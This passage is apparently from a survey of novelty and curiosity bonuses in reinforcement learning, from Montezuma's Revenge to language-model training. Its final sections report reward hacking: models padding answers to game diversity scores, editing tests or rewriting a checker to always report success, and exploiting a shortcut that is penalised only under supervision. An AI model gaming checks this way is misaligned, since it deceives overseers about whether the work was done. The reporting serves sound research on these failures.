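Because the size of the errors varies between games and over the course of training, the program divides the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. Burda and colleagues also counted future bonuses beyond "game over", but not future task rewards. They reasoned that a player who risks a difficult jump to reach a secret room loses only some time by failing, and that an agent would be too cautious to try if it treated the end of the game as the end of all bonuses. To make this possible, the agent estimated future task rewards and future bonuses separately.

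Burda and colleagues' main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The first level has 24 rooms. The best earlier methods that didn't use human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state relied on pseudo-counts and had found about half of them. With the distillation bonus and no task reward, agents consistently found more than half, and one run found 21. With both rewards, the best agent often found 22 and occasionally finished the level. As far as they knew, this agent was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their training runs used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

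Researchers were still using the bonus on this game six years later. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), for example, the agent explores using random network distillation, mostly with the original settings. By then, others were adapting novelty bonuses to language models.

### Surprise and disagreement in language models

A language model almost never writes the same long solution twice, so plain counts fail as they do for game screens. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead converted each solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells by similarity and counted the solutions in each cell. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying new lines of reasoning.

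GRPO also changes what β does, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and two earn a novelty bonus of 0.1, those two get advantages of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. A bonus of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. When every answer gets the same task reward, even a tiny bonus determines the whole update. This provides a signal on problems where plain GRPO has none, but it favours answers that are new and still wrong.

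CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, takes its bonus from the model's own confidence. For an answer of T tokens, it measures surprise as

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t)

where π(o_t) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The value is 0.1 if the tokens typically had a probability of 90%, and 0.5 if they typically had 61%. The total reward is

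r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the task reward, α scales the surprise, ω is a weight that falls during training, and κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Take α = 0.5, κ = 4 and ω = 1 as an illustration, with a grader that gives 1 or −1.

| Answer | Confident (B = 0.1) | Surprising (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.95 | −0.75 |

Surprising right answers receive the highest reward and confident mistakes the lowest. The cap ensures that every wrong answer receives less than every right one. An entropy bonus cannot make these distinctions, because it depends on the whole distribution at each step, not on the token the model chose.

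The second part of CDE applies to PPO, a training algorithm that uses a network called a critic to predict the final reward from the answer so far. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads and trained each on a different random share of the data. The heads' predictions vary more when few similar answers have come up in training, so CDE uses their standard deviation as the bonus. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this standard deviation estimates a count-based bonus. In their experiments, it fell steadily during training and was higher on unfamiliar questions.

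They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus, constant weight | 48.2 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus, weight falling steadily | 48.7 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus, weight falling along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
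| GRPO with surprise bonus, weight high and then cut abruptly | 50.6 |
| PPO | 46.5 |
| PPO with 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6 |

The timing of the bonus mattered as much as its presence. A bonus that never faded brought no gain on average, and the policy's entropy kept fluctuating. The main reported gain of 2.4 points comes from the best of four schedules, on a single model, so a developer's first attempt would probably gain less.

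As a side effect, the bonus improved calibration. Early in plain GRPO training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The difference disappeared as training went on, so confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was correct. With the surprise bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

### Unusual directions in the model's internal space

Surprise is a crude measure of novelty, since an answer can be improbable just because of its wording. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare answers by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a text. They average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of an answer and compress the result to 512 numbers, which gives a vector h. For a group of k answers, the bonus for answer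 i is

b_i = h_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ h_i, with Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

where the sum over j runs over the whole group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Statisticians call this quantity a leverage score. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high for an answer that points in a direction the others rarely use.

Suppose h has only two numbers, seven answers have h = (1, 0), and the eighth has h = (0, 1). With λ = 1, the matrix Σ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2. In a simple case like this, the bonus is 1/(N + λ), where N is the number of answers in that direction. The bonus again depends on a visit count, but it also works when answers are only partly alike.

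Tuyls and colleagues first used the idea without any training. The model writes a large pool of answers, and a program selects the most varied ones, one at a time, and sends only those to the grader. With Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced the number of answers the grader had to check before finding a correct one by over 50% on most tasks. The model still has to write the whole pool, so the method suits problems where checking an answer takes a lot of time or money. In a test on protein sequences, finding a plausible protein took 240.3 checks on average with random selection and 6.7 with varied selection, though a computer model did the checking instead of a laboratory.

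The method depends on the quality of the hidden states. It helped the strongest models on almost every task, but it either did nothing for the weakest models or made them worse. It also failed on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers have hidden states that look novel, even though the answers are no more likely to be right.

For training, the researchers added the bonus to the task reward in GRPO, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results bear on the dispute about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. When the models had many attempts, plain GRPO again did worse than the original model, while the version with the bonus matched or beat it. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the version with the bonus solved as many with 80 attempts as plain GRPO did with 256. Its answers to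 another mathematics set were also less probable under the original model, whereas plain GRPO moved towards answers that the original model already favoured.

These gains are mostly at large k. With only a few attempts, the bonus helped little and sometimes lowered scores slightly, so a user who asks once would hardly notice it. The program also computes novelty separately for each group of answers, so it rewards an answer for differing from the others in its group even if the model wrote the same thing many times earlier in training.

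### A novelty bonus for a search agent

Both of those methods reward variety in written answers. An agent that uses tools can also vary in what it finds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured it with PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. Extra attempts cannot always make up for missing rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent has to look up the director first, so it cannot reliably find the answer with one search per attempt, however many attempts it makes.

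They trained the agent on 200 questions, half of which needed two searches in sequence like this, and tested it on 100 new questions of that kind. Given 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the untrained model solved 77. After GRPO with only a task reward, the agent solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved 73. Unlike in the mathematics studies, the reinforcement-trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts. With a single attempt, it solved 33.5%, slightly less than the untrained model's 36.3%.

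Another version added a novelty bonus (β = 0.1) for each attempt whose set of retrieved pages differed from that of every other attempt in the training batch. This agent solved 78 questions, gaining four and losing three. Its net expansion was therefore one, compared with a net expansion of four under the plain task reward.

The comparison is weak evidence against novelty bonuses. A memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, and the plain agent also solved only 78 questions when Zhai and colleagues tested it at step 850. The counts are also noisy. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so questions can enter or leave the "solvable" set by luck. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the plain agent gained three and lost three.

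Zhai and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the bonus added little. In 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model already produced about 40 different sequences of searches, and the agent trained without the bonus produced about 45. Training seems to have mainly improved how the agent used the pages it found, which a bonus for finding different pages doesn't address.

### Whether sampling amounts to curiosity

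Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling any of this curiosity. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, they argue that agents built on language models explore only by chance. The model's weights are fixed while the agent runs, so raising the temperature, drawing more candidates or searching a tree of options changes how the program samples from the model, but not what the model has learned about its surroundings.

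Drawing on older research in reinforcement learning, they set four requirements for a curious agent:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve during the run because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for how much it expects to learn from them.
- What it has learned remains available after the original observations have left its context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can read at once.

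An open-ended curious agent must also decide for itself what is worth investigating.

Their example compares two agents that study a new material. Both act, observe and remember, but only the second chooses its actions in order to learn. The first generates varied hypotheses by sampling, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes, but has no estimate of which experiment would be most informative. The second keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the possible experiments, and runs the one that would best distinguish between them. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

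By this standard, the surprise bonus in CDE measures the wrong thing, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to its own words, which need not reflect anything about the outside world. The same objection would apply to the representation bonus, which compares a model's answers with one another. It applies less well to CDE's critics, which predict the grader's verdict, although their disagreement guides the model only in training. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied sampling is useful but object that researchers describe it with a word that should mean more.

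The main reply appeals to in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to information in its prompt without changing its weights. As an agent reads error messages and test results, it gets better at predicting how the program it's working on will behave. Some researchers describe this as an implicit form of Bayesian inference, in which the text so far makes some explanations more probable and others less. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, but they answer that the agent still doesn't choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that it loses the improvement once the text drops out of its context window.

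Amayuelas and colleagues add that neither gap can be closed by prompting, which seems too strong. A developer can instruct an agent to list its hypotheses, predict the result of each possible experiment, pick the most informative one and save the outcome to a file. Their own best example, a system called WorldLLM, meets all four requirements without changing the model's weights. It keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language and revises them as results come in. Whether an ordinary agent follows such instructions well enough needs to be tested, and Amayuelas and colleagues propose suitable tests. One is to offer the agent two actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one.

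### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

In-context learning helps only if the agent uses what it reads. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* left solution files in command-line tasks and also planted solutions in software repairs and in everyday errands, such as managing email, in simulated apps. For the errands, the help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

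| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Software repair | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday errands | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. On the errands, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of the command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap or using it could count as cheating. The researchers had another model read what two of the agents wrote in the steps after seeing the solution, and it found no case where an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. The agents mostly carried on without mentioning it. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, but a second test also suggests that the agents weren't ignoring the solution out of suspicion. When the researchers put it into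 the prompt or the agent's first reasoning step, the agents used it and solved far more tasks.

Several conditions changed how often agents followed up. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate on the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool made agents better at software repair but less likely to look at the solution they had found. The prompt that worked best told agents to investigate every discovered file before proceeding. It also gave the best results on the ordinary command-line tasks with nothing planted, which suggests that attention to unexpected information is useful in normal work.

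The researchers also tried to train for it with three kinds of fine-tuning, including one that removed files and restored them partway through a task, but none raised the rate. Training on a narrow set of tasks made things worse. A model trained only on the errands solved 44% of them in one attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a broader set of command-line tasks, but with ten attempts the broader model led, 69% to 66%. All the models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones may notice more.

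### Thirteen agents on an island

A more recent experiment tested what an agent does with no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each copy was the model Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, with a body that could walk, jump, carry, place and throw. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received no novelty bonus, and its weights never changed. A text file described it as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

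Every hour, the island reset and the agent lost its context. It kept only its files, including notes on past events and how the world worked. The agents built towers, drew pictures with cubes and set up bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown during a jump flew unusually high and guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed. If so, a block thrown while falling should fly less far, and a test confirmed this.

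Afterwards, these agents and 13 otherwise identical agents with empty notes had one hour for each of several set tasks. When told to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, as did two of the newcomers. When asked to put objects on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the newcomers placed 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

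The advantage came from the notes. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent's notes described throwing in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known was possible. Without those passages, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

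This comparison is close to one of the tests that Amayuelas and colleagues propose, in which an agent must retain what it learned after losing its context, as long as its saved files remain. But the comparison measures success at tasks, not the accuracy of predictions. It also doesn't show that free exploration is an especially good way to learn, because the newcomers had spent no time on the island, and 30 hours of assigned practice might have helped as much or more.

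It is also unclear whether the agents were curious in any deeper sense. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at UC Berkeley quoted in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), points out that they may just have been following the prompt or imitating people. Cloos and colleagues ran five further agents with a shorter prompt and without the file that described a curious character. These runs help test whether the agents were following the prompt, but not whether they were imitating people, since the model learned from human writing in either case.

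The agents' notes also preserved their mistakes. One agent wrongly recorded that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it had to throw them to build towers. It became one of the weakest tower builders but improved when the researchers deleted the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a raised platform and did not reach one in 30 hours or in the tests that followed. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures on the ground, with a different subject in each of 25 consecutive hours.

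## How novelty-seeking agents game their rewards

An agent that seeks novelty can hack its rewards in two ways. It may collect the novelty bonus without making progress on its task, because the bonus also rewards novelty that has nothing to do with the task. Its wider search may also find a loophole in the grader that lets it get the task reward without doing the work. A better bonus can prevent the first problem, but changing the bonus doesn't close loopholes in the grader.

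### The noisy television

The standard example of a gamed bonus is a television showing static. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and a run lasts 100 steps. If it also gets a curiosity bonus of 0.05 for each step it watches the static, watching for the whole run earns 5, so the agent gets a higher combined reward by never looking for the goal. Discounting doesn't change this, since the static is still worth about 3.2 with γ = 0.99. Dividing the bonus by ten would reduce the total for 100 steps of static to 0.5, but a run of 1,000 steps would bring it back to 5, and a smaller bonus also gives the agent less help in finding the goal.

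Elsewhere in the maze, the bonus shrinks as the agent's predictions improve, but the agent can never learn to predict static. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. Researchers distinguish this aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience. A useful bonus would reward only epistemic uncertainty, but prediction error includes both.

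The method of Pathak and colleagues predicts learned features instead of pixels. It should ignore static on a distant wall, because the agent's actions don't affect the static. This protection is lost if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. The picture then reveals which action the agent took, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about the picture.

### Putting the screen in the environment

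In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) placed agents in mazes of four and six rooms and gave them an action that did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without this action, a curious agent visited more of the maze than an agent with no curiosity bonus, but adding the action sharply reduced the number of places the curious agent visited.

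Mavor-Parker and colleagues then added a button to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and trained agents on the bonus alone. The button trapped agents that used Pathak and colleagues' features and agents that used random network distillation, even though distillation doesn't predict the future. They suggest that distillation remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new images, because the predictor has to learn each one separately.

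A bonus can leave an agent worse off than no bonus. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) put an agent in a 3D maze with a television that it carried and could watch at any time. Finding a red box earned a reward of 1. After 4 million training steps, an agent with no bonus averaged 0.85, while one using random network distillation averaged roughly 0.72. Le and colleagues then added a memory that stores past surprises and gives a bonus only when a new surprise differs from them, which raised the average to 0.9. This was the only bonus tested that beat having none, and the margin was small.

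### Paying for learning progress

One repair is to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the bonus as

b = E[log(previous error)] − log(current error)

The current error comes from the agent's predictor after its latest update. A second network estimates the average error the predictor would have made in the same situation before that update. For static, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the bonus is zero. If an update halves the error in a new corridor from 0.2 to 0.1, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. In a thoroughly familiar corridor, the error is low but no longer changes, so the bonus is also zero.

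The second network uses averaging to avoid a problem that can arise if the program saves the old predictor and runs it again for comparison. Hou and colleagues prove that such a direct comparison can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something, because a single old predictor may have predicted well by chance.

The method was tested in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. When one room had a wall of random pixels, the agent visited 1,434 places, more than any rival. When the idle action displayed a random photograph, it visited 1,340, again the most. Across these two conditions and a maze without noise, it averaged 1,348 places, compared with 1,252 for the next best method.

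They also removed the usual rewards from Mountain Car, a simple driving task, and gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and showed random numbers. The table gives the percentage of possible positions and speeds that agents with each bonus reached, averaged over five training runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 |
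| Distance from earlier situations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Error in learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because its results with noise varied by about 15 points between training runs. Curiosity may not explain all of each drop, since any agent that used the extra control by accident lost time while the car stood still.

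The table also shows that, without noise, several simpler bonuses led to wider exploration than this repair did. The mathematical link between the bonus and what the agent learns also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. And rewarding learning progress still rewards the agent for learning useless facts. An agent watching a television that repeats a long film would earn a bonus until it could predict every scene.

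### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead have the network estimate how noisy each outcome is. It predicts both the next observation and a variance σ² for that prediction, and the bonus is

b = (prediction error)² − ησ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Training minimises

½ [(prediction error)²/σ² + λ log σ²]

A higher variance makes the first term smaller but the second one larger. For a given situation, their sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ = 1, the network learns a variance of 0.25 for the static pixel. With η = 1, the average bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A new room with the same squared error but an estimated variance of 0.05 gives a bonus of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

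In the grid mazes, the random numbers hardly affected this agent. It also did far better than the other curious agents in Mario and Space Invaders when the button was present, though the agents using distillation or learned features did better without it.

The weakness is that the bonus depends on the network's noise estimates, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues accept may be unreliable in places the network has barely seen. If it estimated a variance of 0.30 for the new room, the bonus would be −0.05 and the agent would learn to stay away. In the mazes, the researchers prevented this by setting negative bonuses to zero. The network also takes time to learn to estimate the noise. Hou and colleagues compared the two fixes on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both kinds of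 pair after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting bonus took about 400, and until then it was larger for the random pairs.

### Fading the bonus out

A developer can also leave the bonus unchanged but reduce its weight during training until only the task reward counts. This worked best for the surprise bonus of Dai and colleagues. It eventually removes the incentive to watch the screen, but perhaps very late. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0, the screen that earns 5 remains more valuable than the goal until the weight drops below 0.2, in the last fifth of training.

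Fading the bonus also depends on the agent finding the goal before the bonus is gone. An agent that spent its earlier training watching the screen then has no task reward to learn from, and is no better off than an agent that never had a bonus. The developer has to choose the schedule without knowing how long the agent will take to find the goal.

### Bonuses that cancel out

There is a form of extra reward that an agent cannot profit from collecting, however long it tries. The method, potential-based shaping, goes back to a 1999 proof by Ng and others. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how desirable it is to be there. On moving from s to s′, the agent receives

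F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It gains when it moves to a better situation and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a run of T steps, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]

Each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, the extra reward always totals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the extra reward is still the best.

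Suppose the television has a potential of 1 and every other place has 0, with γ = 0.99. The agent gets a reward of 0.99 for walking up to the television, −0.01 for watching for one step, and −1 for leaving. After discounting, these add up to 0.99 − 0.0099 − 0.9801 = 0. The agent gains nothing from the detour, however long it watches.

This guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. Novelty bonuses, such as those based on visit counts, also don't fit the classical formula, because its potentials depend only on the current situation, while novelty depends on what the agent has seen before.

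### Potentials that depend on experience

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the method to novelty. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) describes learning using a state that includes the agent's whole history h as well as its current situation. The potential Φ can then measure what the agent knows, and the extra reward becomes γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}).

Their analysis splits the value of a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is the increase in expected reward due to what it has learned. Exploring an empty part of a maze has a positive value of information because the agent no longer needs to search there. Watching television has none unless what the agent learns helps it earn more reward. This explains why prediction error is a poor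 guide when the agent is in front of the screen, and why a reward for learning progress would overvalue watching the film.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping of this form never changes which learning strategy is best. For ordinary training, where the aim is a good final policy, they also require that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Its total rise is then limited, so late enough in training, the remaining increases are too small to make a noticeably worse policy look best.

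One test of potential-based shaping used a machine with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 per pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and each pull added an extra reward of γ times the new potential minus the old potential, with γ = 0.9. After 50 levers, the extra reward is 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for a new lever and 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 for an old one, so the agent has an incentive to try a new one. Once it has tried all 100, the extra reward is −10 for every pull, and only the task reward distinguishes the levers. The agent tried more levers than it did without shaping and still settled on the right one.

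An entropy bonus failed in the same test, where the agent kept switching between the right lever and others. The bonus for each pull was ten times the entropy of the agent's last ten pulls. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per pull, all from the task. Pulling another lever once in every ten pulls earns an average of about 12.3 per pull, with 9 from the task and about 3.3 from the bonus (using natural logarithms).

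Lidayan and colleagues found similar results in Mountain Car, where the car has to build up speed by first climbing the slope opposite its goal and receives a reward of −1 at each step. When they added a reward for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal so it could collect more of the added reward. Using the same distance as a classical potential removed that incentive but didn't speed up learning. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far removed the incentive and also sped up learning.

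Two potentials have been proposed for rewarding curiosity. The agent gains reward when a potential rises and loses reward when it falls. The first potential is a fixed model's prediction error in the current situation, which attracts the agent to unfamiliar places but takes back the reward when it leaves. The second is the highest accuracy that the agent's own predictor has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching static on a screen cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely, so it eventually stops earning the agent reward. Developers can replace the model and the examples during training, but only between runs.

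This repair is the most principled, but its guarantee holds only eventually, with no limit on how long the agent may waste time first. Lidayan and colleagues also tested it mainly on small problems, and someone has to design each potential by hand.

### Odd text and superficial variety

For a language model, the equivalent of static is text that is improbable or different but no better. Dai and colleagues warn that their surprise bonus could favour low-quality text if it had no limit. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the bonus is half the surprise, a wrong answer with a surprise of 5 would score −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 without a cap. That is more than a confident right answer would score. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus, which prevents this.

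The 2026 study *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* trained a model on such an internal signal, a reward computed from the entropy of the model's tokens. Accuracy on a programming test rose briefly, then fell as the answers became very short. At a sampling temperature of 0.8, accuracy peaked at 15.9% and ended at 12.8%. At 1.2, it peaked earlier, at 15.2%, and ended at 11.7%. More randomness didn't prevent the collapse, but the results at the two temperatures differed only slightly.

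A model can raise its diversity score by changing its wording, which is easier than changing its ideas. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the task reward by a diversity score. In one version, the score was the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same problem. The model raised it by inserting text in other languages and remarks about how hard the problem was. Wrong answers had a task reward of zero, so this padding increased the total reward only when the answer was correct.

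In another version, a trained classifier labelled pairs of answers as the same or different in meaning. An answer's score was the share of the other answers that differed from it in meaning, so rewording alone did not raise the score. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base as percentages, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
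| No further training | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| Correctness only | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Correctness × difference in meaning | 26.9 | 61.0 |

The superficial score slightly hurt results with one attempt and slightly improved them with 128. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests, where the two scores produced almost equally varied wording. But the model rewarded for varied wording averaged 3.59 meaningfully different answers per request, while the one rewarded for varied meaning averaged 5.49. A model trained for quality alone averaged 2.08.

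Models can still game a diversity reward that compares the meanings of answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and rewarded answers that were far apart. When the only quality check was whether the final result was correct, the model gave the correct answer and then added random text to raise its diversity score. They tried to fix this using the answer's similarity to the prompt, but the model learned to game that too. They then switched to a reward model, a network trained to score the quality of the whole answer.

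The formula for combining distances also matters, because a high average distance doesn't require many different answers. Imagine four answers as points on a line from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, they are 0.56 apart on average. With two at each end, the average rises to 0.67, although there are only two different answers. Chen and colleagues saw this when they asked a model to recommend a city to visit. Trained on average distance, it mostly recommended two cities. They got more variety with a determinant, which measures the volume the answers span together. For two answers represented as vectors of length 1 with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero if the answers are identical.

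*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) scores an answer's novelty by its distance to the nearest other answer, so duplicates score zero. It also sets a minimum standard of quality and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. These additions block the tricks its developers knew about, all of which a simpler score would have rewarded.

The rule that looks safest is to reward diversity only when an answer is correct. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this, caps the bonus, and emphasizes exploration early in training. According to the paper, models can earn rewards for variety much more easily than for correctness, especially on hard problems. But if every answer to a problem is wrong, none earns a bonus, and the model again has nothing to learn from on the problems where exploration would help most.

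### Loopholes that exploration finds

Even if the novelty bonus is sound, the task reward may not be. A coding agent whose grader runs a test file can pass by writing a correct program or by editing the tests. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever approach the agent tries and is rewarded for. Suppose the agent edits the tests once in 10,000 attempts. Over 8,000 training attempts, it has a 55% chance of doing so at least once. If wider exploration raises the rate to one in 1,000, the chance is above 99.9%. When an edit earns the reward, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct program.

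*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows models learning such tricks. In its experiments, models could edit the files that determine whether they had solved a number puzzle. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, mostly by changing the target number to one it could reach, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to cheat only after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It then rewrote the checking function to always report success, and its cheating rate peaked at about 96%. This fits the idea that a model has to produce a trick before training can reinforce it.

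A curiosity bonus can lead an agent to a scoring loophole by accident. In the game Bank Heist, the player drives between banks, which move to random positions each time the car leaves the maze and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with a curiosity bonus and no task reward drove in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new positions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which raised the agent's score even as it covered less of the maze. A version that subtracted the estimated noise from its bonus explored more but scored lower, so a developer who judged exploration by score would have chosen the agent that explored less.

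Searching more widely after training carries the same risk. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this can lead to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. Suppose one answer in 100 is bad but scores higher than any good one. The program picks a bad answer 1% of the time with one sample, about 10% with ten and about 63% with 100. The paper proposes lowering the scores of answers that look atypical. This protects against strange answers that fool the reward model, but it may also reject good answers that are unusual.

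### Whether more exploration means more cheating

A direct test would keep the grader fixed, vary only the amount of exploration during training and count how often the agent cheats. None of the experiments above does this. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) come closest in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles, each with an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In one puzzle, a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, though the designer never wants the agent to take it. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the observed reward, learned to take the shortcut. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

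Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the agents explore more. A prompt telling the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move increased exploration at first, but the agent still settled on the shortcut once it found it, only later than before. Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two made no difference. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the cheating unchanged, and one of 0.1 made the output incoherent. More exploration didn't increase cheating here, but the agents already found the shortcut almost immediately, so there was little room for an increase. We can therefore conclude little from this experiment about loopholes that are hard to find.

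Exploration may also help an agent abandon a loophole. Çağatan and Zhao describe the agents' behaviour as a failure to explore, in which a model competent enough to find a quick reward never tries the intended solution. Results from one puzzle support this. The agent has to reach a goal on an island and loses 1 point per step. Most of the trained models walked into the water, which ended the run and stopped the penalties. In one training run, the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. But drowning was more a poor strategy than a loophole, because reaching the goal scored higher. An agent that had reached the goal once therefore had good reason to return.

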